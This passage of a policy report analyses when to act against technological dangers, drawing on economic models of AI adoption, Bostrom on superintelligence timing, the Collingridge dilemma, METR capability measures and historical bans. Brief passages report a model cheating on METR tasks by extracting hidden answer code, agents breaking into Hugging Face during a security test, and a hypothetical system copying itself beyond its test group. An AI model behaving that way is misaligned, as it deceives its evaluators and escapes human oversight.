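In the same example, the case for acting now is stronger if part of the cost of prevention can be recovered. Suppose the government could get back 8 of the 10 units if the threat turned out not to be real. Acting now would then cost 12 − 0.98 × 8, or about 4.2. With a signal that always comes in time, the late safeguard would have to work at least 84% of the time for waiting to be better, instead of 45%. A government would recover a larger share of the cost by repealing a law than by scrapping a custom-built defence system.

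Improving the warning while waiting is often better than either building the safeguard now or doing nothing until the signal comes. If s is 40%, waiting costs 13.2 and acting now costs 12. Suppose a monitoring programme that costs 1 would raise s to 60%. Waiting would then cost 10.8 including the programme, less than either alternative. A government that can't decide whether to act now should first ask what it would cost to improve the warning.

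### Economic models of AI adoption

Waiting in the example means postponing a precaution, but in most economic models of AI it means postponing the technology, which is itself the precaution. Option value can therefore support opposite policies. An official who is unsure whether AI is dangerous may want to allow it now and keep the option of restricting it later, or hold it back now and keep the option of releasing it later.

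Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can adopt a new technology while society learns over time about the risk of misuse. They find that the best adoption path is gradual and convex, starting slowly and speeding up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Rapid improvement increases what society stands to lose from a mistake, and it also places most of the benefits in the future, so a short delay sacrifices few of them.

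Unregulated companies will adopt a new technology too quickly if they don't bear all of the damage it does to society. A single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, presumably because an error in medicine or power supply does more harm than an error in advertising.

These results assume that knowledge comes with time. Joshua Gans objected in a 2025 article in *Economic Policy* that people may discover the harms of AI only by using it. If so, a government that holds back adoption until it understands the risks could wait forever. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because harms then come to light sooner and regulators can respond. He finds the case stronger if adoption is reversible.

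Suppose, in the worked example, that the only way to learn whether the technology would do 1,000 units of damage is to use it, and that releasing it to 1% of users would reveal the answer. The trial does 1% of the damage if the threat is real, an expected loss of 0.2. Adding the 3 for a late safeguard that works 90% of the time gives about 3.2, far below the 12 for acting now. But if the trial itself could set off the whole catastrophe, for instance because the system copies itself beyond the test group, its expected loss is the full 20. Gans's argument is therefore strong for harms that grow with use and show up in small numbers first, such as bad medical advice or lost jobs, but weak for a harm that might happen all at once.

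*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. The company chooses how far to scale up at each date, and it can never scale back down. The model allows for harms that neither kind of learning would reveal alone, such as side effects that appear only when many people have used a technology for a long time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ because it either bears less of the harm than society or keeps more of the gains.

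The economists compare every tax and limit the regulator could impose, judging each by its worst result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences it might have. The best policy by this test is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the level of the technology that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator works out the level it would choose at each date if it controlled the technology itself, and forbids the company to exceed it.

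The company wants to go faster than society would like. If it stops below the cap, it has therefore probably learned something bad, and society is glad that it stopped. If it has learned something good, the cap prevents it from exploiting the difference between its interests and society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove, for a finite set of technology levels, that the speed limit is the only such policy that the regulator would always want to keep. Under other policies, the regulator might later be tempted to break its word, and companies would anticipate this.

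Even with this guarantee, the regulator can't work out its own preferred path without an initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and experts disagree most about that number. A cap also can't help if companies are too cautious, because it can only slow them down. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where caps should be set and how to enforce them. They suspect that AI may still be some distance from needing any, because scaling so far has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

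### Time for safety research

Waiting can also give people time to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much delay this would take. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI systems more capable and making them safer. A regulator wants to promise that the danger of catastrophe in any month will stay below a ceiling and that, to keep a rival from taking the lead, no stage of development will arrive more than a year late.

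The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made estimates for the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months, with a 75% chance that people would permanently lose control of AI.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan infers from the forecasters' judgements, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17.2 months in total. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of permitted delay. The company can therefore keep both promises only if research is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan estimates. If the rival were only six months behind,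 the minimum would be 17.2/24, or about 72%.

This is a minimum, because a company that spends everything on safety never builds the next model. Gan therefore also looks for a plan that would work. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, while its computing power quadruples. It then follows its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. At that productivity, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers get nothing until the end of the 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the company's services.

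Gan also derives the value of pausing for a month, measured as the reduction in total danger:

value of a month = mA − w

Here m is the rate at which research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from existing models. At the start of the period, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It becomes negative after 15.9 months at full speed, because by then the existing model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still ahead. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only prolongs exposure to existing models.

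Pausing early is therefore usually best in this model. If a company moves its development resources into safety for a year at the start, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. But if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless for later models, the best time to pause is just after the ninth month. Choosing the best time then lowers the risk only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

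Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this sense, and Gan says his figures follow from other people's judgements. He also assumes that the company obeys the rule, that computing power keeps growing during the delay, and that the rival can be treated as a fixed deadline. The last assumption may be the weakest, because a real rival might respond to a pause by speeding up or by agreeing to pause too.

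### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the harm of delay in lives, rather than in services lost to customers as Gan does. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 62 million people die every year, and he thinks a superintelligence could find cures for disease and ageing. If he is right, people it could have saved will die during each year of delay.

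His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they stay as healthy as a 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies. With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or if x is below about 97%. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

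These limits compare launching now with never launching, but people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom therefore adds a rate at which research reduces the risk. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But in his model 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them, or 2% of the population, would have survived an immediate launch. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months.

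The table shows the best delay when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row adds one assumption to those above it. The values come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
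| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

People should wait longest when research reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. With an initial risk of 50% and the assumptions of the first row, they should launch at once if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, they should wait just 1.7 years, because little risk then remains.

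Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after a superintelligence is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan instead prefers an early pause. They differ mainly because Bostrom expects much more from late research, and because Gan counts the danger from the models that exist during the pause.

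Testing adds option value to the plan because researchers can wait longer after bad results and less after good ones. Bostrom models this by having them test the system repeatedly and launch only once the results look good enough. If the system is five years away and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year until then, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

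This paper's striking results depend heavily on its assumptions. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the 97% limit to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away. The short delays also depend on the model's simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years at a constant death rate. The actual rate is less than 0.8% (62 million deaths among some 8 billion people), since most people are far from old age. At that rate, a year's wait in the 20% example would gain about two percentage points and lose only about 0.6. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay in that example would still be several years instead of eight months.

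Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. If future generations count too, the answer can change completely, as he showed in a 2003 article. A ten-year delay would give up one part in 100,000 of a million-year future for humanity, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. In a preface to the forum version, he writes that he had planned to analyse this perspective as well but left it for future work, which he might never do. He also leaves out more exotic questions, such as the moral status of digital minds.

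In the models, one decision-maker chooses the launch date, which nobody can do in reality. Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later calls for one, move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Chips might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance abruptly when it ended. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

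### Assumptions that reverse the answer

All of these models assume somebody will act on what they learn. A signal has no option value if the government ignores it. Suppose the signal in the worked example comes in time with probability 80%, but the government acts on it only half the time. The effective value of s is then 40%, and waiting is worse than acting now. A government with a record of ignoring warnings therefore has a reason to act before it gets one. Bostrom makes a similar point about safety tests, which are worth much less if the people who decide on a launch are unwilling to change their plans because of the results.

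The same problem affects precautions meant to be temporary. A government may adopt a pause because it can lift it later, but this can be hard in practice, because officials who lift it will get the blame if something goes wrong, while few people will blame them for keeping it. Releasing a technology can also be hard to reverse once companies depend on it and hire lobbyists to defend it. Anyone on either side who argues that a decision is reversible has to say who would reverse it and why they would want to.

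Nearly every assumption favours an immediate ban on giving machines launch authority. A legislature can repeal the ban, s could be close to zero because a warning might not come in time, and nobody would want to learn about the danger by giving machines that authority. As with Gardiner's conditions, the answer is less clear for a government that fears a strike on its leadership.

Someone who expects the harms of frontier AI to appear gradually and in small numbers has good reason to side with Gans and learn from use. Someone who thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover has more reason to slow down, provided that safety researchers use the time well. Two people who agree on these points may still want very different delays if one counts only people now alive and the other also counts future generations.

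## How the window for prevention narrows

In the worked example, waiting was worthwhile only if the signal came early enough to build the late safeguard. For many technologies, this becomes less likely over time because the same safeguard takes longer to build and costs more once people depend on the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a young technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

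### Collingridge's dilemma and leaded petrol

Collingridge's own example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later these harms were obvious, but cars had become very hard to change.

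Leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year several refinery workers died of lead poisoning. In 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference, where some doctors warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. Sales stopped for about a year. A ban would have been cheap then, but an expert committee found no good grounds for one and asked for more research. By 1973, when the US government began to phase out lead, most American petrol contained it, and the ban for road vehicles was not complete until 1996.

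This case fits the dilemma only partly, because people in 1925 already knew that lead was a poison. They lacked proof that the small amounts in exhaust harmed the public. Croy objects to the dilemma on similar grounds. He argues that knowledge comes by degrees, so people are seldom either completely ignorant or fully informed too late. With partial knowledge, they can at least keep some alternatives in development. One alternative in the 1920s was ethanol, which engineers knew also prevented knocking.

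Collingridge advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, in which they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy replies that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. His objection is weaker for machine launch, where people already know how bad a mistake could be.

### Why control becomes harder

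Leaded petrol became difficult to ban partly because refineries produced it and many engines relied on the lead to protect their valves. Collingridge called this kind of dependence entrenchment. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he found mistakes most expensive to correct in technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. Entrenchment can be reversed as equipment wears out. American regulators, for example, required new cars to run on unleaded petrol and waited for the old ones to be scrapped. Lost skills can be harder to recover. An air force that has reassigned the people who checked radar data by hand has to train new ones before it can do without the software.

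A mature technology also has companies that can afford lobbyists and experts. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the lead industry, was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. Genus and Stirling note that his findings determined a safety limit that turned out to be wrong. Governments can counter such influence by funding independent research, but about 30 years passed before another scientist, Clair Patterson, seriously challenged Kehoe's view.

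As a technology spreads, more actors have to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. If each holder has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three holders and only 8% with fifty. Spread can occasionally be reversed for physical objects, as when South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons, but it is practically irreversible for software. Once a developer has published an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies.

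Competition makes restraint harder even when the number of actors stays the same, because a company or state that holds back may lose its position to a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. In November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that his company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. States face the same pressure. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that they define security risks to suit themselves and use their AI laws to gain an advantage, which also makes it harder for them to learn from each other's rules. Rivals could end this pressure quickly by agreeing to hold back, but each would want to check that the other complied.

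That check can become impossible. In 1968 the United States began flight tests of missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. The superpowers could then have policed a ban from a distance, because each could observe the other's tests. Once the missiles were in silos, satellite photographs could not show how many warheads each carried. The two sides recovered some of this ability in the 1990s by letting inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles, which required far more trust and access than watching a test.

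Finally, a safeguard may need more time than a crisis allows. American officers took about six minutes to expose the false alarm of 1979, so the same check would be useless if leaders had to decide within five. States can sometimes regain time. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States withdrew its Pershing II missiles from West Germany, where they had been roughly ten minutes' flight from Soviet territory.

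### Windows that open late

Prevention sometimes becomes easier with time, because some measures are politically impossible until an accident happens. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill for stricter drug regulation had stalled in Congress when Americans learned in July 1962 that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects. A version of the bill became law in October. It could pass so quickly because Kefauver and his staff had already spent years working on it. People can't count on an accident to make prevention possible when the first accident might be the catastrophe.

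A new technology can also reopen the window for prevention. In the 1970s American carmakers began to fit catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so companies that had long relied on leaded petrol now needed unleaded petrol. An opponent of leaded petrol in 1960 might reasonably have thought the window had closed for good.

### When a measure is already late

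A measure is late if the danger arrives before it takes effect. With T for the date when the danger arrives and L for the lead time, the condition is

T < now + L

Nobody knows T, so what matters is the probability that this condition holds, which a median forecast doesn't give. For example, two forecasters might be considering a measure that takes three years. The first puts the median arrival six years away and is fairly sure of it, with a 2% chance of arrival within three years. The second puts the median 15 years away but is very unsure, with a 15% chance within three years. The second forecaster has more reason to worry that the measure will be late, although her median is nine years later.

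If work on the measure starts a year late, the extra risk is the probability that the danger arrives in the fourth year. The first forecaster may think this quite likely, so she may still have more to lose from the delay.

A weak measure that takes effect soon can be better than a strong one that takes years. Suppose a danger is certain to arrive eventually, with a 5% chance within one year and a 40% chance within five. A treaty that takes five years and then works 90% of the time has a 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, chance of preventing the harm. An emergency rule that takes one year and works only 60% of the time does slightly better, at 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. If the chance of arrival within five years were 20%, the treaty would be better, at 72%. Both can also be used together, so that the rule gives some protection while negotiators finish the treaty.

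Lead times can also be longer than they look. In early December 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, American security agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, or codes designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker can copy encrypted records today and read them once somebody learns to break the old codes. If a hospital needs five years to replace its codes and must keep patient records secret for ten, records sent just before the changeover must stay secret until year 15. The hospital is therefore already too late to protect some records if anyone can break the old codes within 15 years.

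### AI progress and the pace of law

The most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates each AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes on half its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

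Over a three-year lead time, the horizon would double about 5.1 times at the slower rate, growing about 35-fold, and nine times at the faster rate, growing 512-fold. These results differ by a factor of almost 15, so neither is much use as a forecast. But both suggest that people who draft a rule today may be regulating systems very unlike any they have been able to test.

METR's figures have become less reliable as AI systems have improved. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the best model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained an expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6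 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same way.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were still rising fast but getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, progress was weaker on tasks that require judgement. For instance, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

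AI agents also have shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. An agent that fails at more than half of the shorter tasks has a horizon of a few hours at most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He adds that the horizon of OpenAI's agents at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

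Naam is probably right about the level, but OpenAI's data do not show slow growth overall. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task that agents could complete in about a quarter of attempts more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's slower rate.

Laws take longer than this. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the main duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment has delayed them by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In 16 months, the horizon would grow fivefold at the slower rate and 16-fold at the faster one. New York's legislature passed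 the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier AI, in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Between those dates, the horizon would grow about sixfold at the slower rate or 25-fold at the faster one.

Legislators can move faster. California's frontier AI law took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. Some rules also stay relevant as AI improves. A duty to report serious incidents makes sense however capable a system is, and a ban on giving machines launch authority does not depend on how long a task they can complete. But a rule that names a particular test can be obsolete before it applies.

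### Whether there will be an agreed alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, there will be no clear sign that it is time to act, though people who want to wait may expect one. AGI means AI roughly as capable as people across the board.

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students sitting with the actors were afraid of looking foolish. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard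 it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expects plenty of evidence that AGI is coming before it arrives, but no signal that would let people act on that evidence without fear of embarrassment.

One of his reasons is that even leading experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was 50 years away. Another reason is that people can explain away any milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, part of what people learned was that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. He also describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

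A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The player always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Suppose each roll stands for a year, a 1 stands for the danger arriving, and a safeguard takes three years to build. The chance that the danger arrives before the safeguard is finished is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, whichever year the work starts. A player who waits for her forecast to get shorter will still be waiting when the 1 comes up. If 14% is enough to justify the safeguard, she should have started in the first year.

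Real forecasts do change as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky's historical cases are also hand-picked, so they can't show how often experts miss a breakthrough. Another of his examples, a survey of AI researchers, is weaker than it looks. Researchers asked when machines could do every occupation gave a median of 121 years, while those asked about every task gave 44. He takes this gap as a sign that they had no real basis for an estimate. Readers pointed out that the first group had just estimated when several individual occupations would be automated, which may have pushed their last answer later.

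The warnings of 2026 partly test his claim. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It called that share very uncertain and warned that the scores cover easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*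 (2026).

These signs did not produce agreement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Whether Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold was also open to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR had concluded from the newer evidence that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

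Outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions give governments that have to be convinced before they act less warning time than the company's own staff have.

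Yudkowsky was less accurate about how people would behave. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep ridiculing fears of catastrophe until the end, yet several of them have publicly supported slowing down. He also proposed a "law of continued failure", by which institutions that handle a danger badly now will handle the next warning badly too. But OpenAI reports that its recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and that it grew significantly faster after the Hugging Face incident. A disputed warning did change what a company did, though this does not show that the effort is sufficient. Universal agreement may not be necessary, since a legislature needs only a majority to pass a law.

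Another reader pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood. People can apply the same idea to AI through if-then commitments, in which they decide in advance how to respond to a warning sign.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

Without an agreed alarm, people still have to decide when to start. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord gave what he calls nearsightedness as his main argument for working later. The further away a danger is, the less people know about its form, so early work can easily address the wrong problem. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* gives an example from the early railways, when the authorities feared that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers, which were far more dangerous.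 Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades too early would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

Other work is more valuable early. Ord's first example is course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction. Correcting a wrong plan early saves more work. He also includes training and better organisation, because people have longer to benefit from them, and recruitment, because new members can recruit others. He suggests that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later.

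His last reason is what he calls serial depth. Some projects have steps that people must complete in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. A treaty on military AI might need agreed definitions, then a method of inspection, then negotiation, ratification and trained inspectors. If each step takes a year, the treaty takes five years, and doubling the staff will not halve that. Ord was least certain of this factor because he did not know how many years ahead such work has to begin.

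Ord wrote when surveys of experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, and he concluded that specific research should mostly wait while people built up their capacity. A shorter horizon weakens that conclusion because capacity has less time to grow. A field that grows by 20% a year is 38 times as large after 20 years but only 1.7 times as large after three. Researchers today can also study systems much closer to the ones they worry about, so their work is less likely to prove irrelevant. Someone who thinks there is a substantial chance of danger within a few years should therefore put more effort into specific safeguards than Ord recommended, and immediately start any work with many steps that must be done in order.

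Mistakes about the target also matter less if people can correct them. In The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI, because they can revise a rule when they know more. They admit that in practice rules tend to persist. The European Union decided to revise its AI Act before all of it applied, but commentators attributed the decision to American pressure, which is a worse reason to revise a rule than having learned more.

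The danger from machine launch is already clear enough for governments to begin specific work, such as drafting a ban and protecting independent checks on warnings. Detailed technical standards for AI systems that nobody has built may have to wait until engineers know how the systems work. Before then, governments can train evaluators and secure legal access to company data, which would be useful whatever form the danger takes.

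## Bans and safeguards adopted before a capability existed

This section compares six cases in which governments and scientists acted early against technological dangers. People usually call three of them successes, one is undecided, and two are failures. In several, a laboratory had already built some version of the technology, but the action came before anyone used it widely. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they can suggest what makes early action work but not how often it works.

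### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg could not rule out that they would spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later, other researchers in California found an easy way to combine genes from different species and multiply them in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories could soon do such experiments.

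In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on putting DNA from animal viruses into them. They admitted that the danger was only potential. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous. The riskiest permitted work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health imposed similar rules on the researchers it funded, and began to relax them a few years later.

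The pause delayed a small class of experiments by seven months, but the rules that followed were a heavier burden. In 1978 a Harvard team had to go to a military research site in Britain for a laboratory secure enough for an experiment with the human insulin gene. Even so, a rival team got bacteria to make human insulin that year, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, and the pause probably prevented no disaster. When scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The pause gave researchers time to find this out safely, but it had a serious gap. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that used the same techniques.

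### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s the US Army had prototypes of lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese company offered a portable one for sale. Doctors knew that a laser could destroy a retina in a fraction of a second and that they could not repair the damage. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s.

In October 1995, states adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It leaves states free to develop and own such lasers, exempts blinding that is a side effect of a legitimate use of lasers, and provides for no inspections.

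Armies gave up little under the 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the month the protocol was adopted, but it kept its laser range-finders, its target markers and the option of dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since. The capability already existed in 1995, so if the protocol achieved anything, it stopped deployment.

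### The search for asteroids

Astronomers who warned of asteroid impacts in the 1980s had good evidence, since geologists had linked an impact to the extinction of the dinosaurs. But they complained of a "giggle factor" because the danger sounded like science fiction. The best-known proposal for a search, Spaceguard, took its name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The evidence grew in 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth.

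In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years. It reached that goal slightly late, on a budget of about $4 million a year for much of the period. None of the asteroids it found will hit the Earth in the next century. If asteroids of this size strike once every 500,000 years on average, the chance of a strike in any given century is 1 in 5,000. Ruling out 90% of them lowers the chance for the next century to about 1 in 50,000.

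The asteroid survey showed that most of the feared danger was absent for now, though it did not change any asteroid's path. If an asteroid had been on course to hit the Earth, the survey would have given people more time to deflect it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. A change of that size would prevent an impact with the Earth only if made years in advance.

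Many smaller near-Earth objects are still undetected. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found less than half. In 2013 a rock about 20 metres across exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might miss it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at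 least a decade, but they asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe.

Sceptics replied that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists had considered this and pointed to nutrients that have no handedness, which some ordinary bacteria can live on. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment without making the organism.

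In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should be off limits. Mirror molecules could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make small ones without any living cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, is harder to decide on because it would help to make such medicines but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. By the scientists' own estimate, the capability is still at least eight years away as of 2026, so the warning can't yet be judged by its outcome. Few laboratories have had to give anything up so far.

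### Two failures

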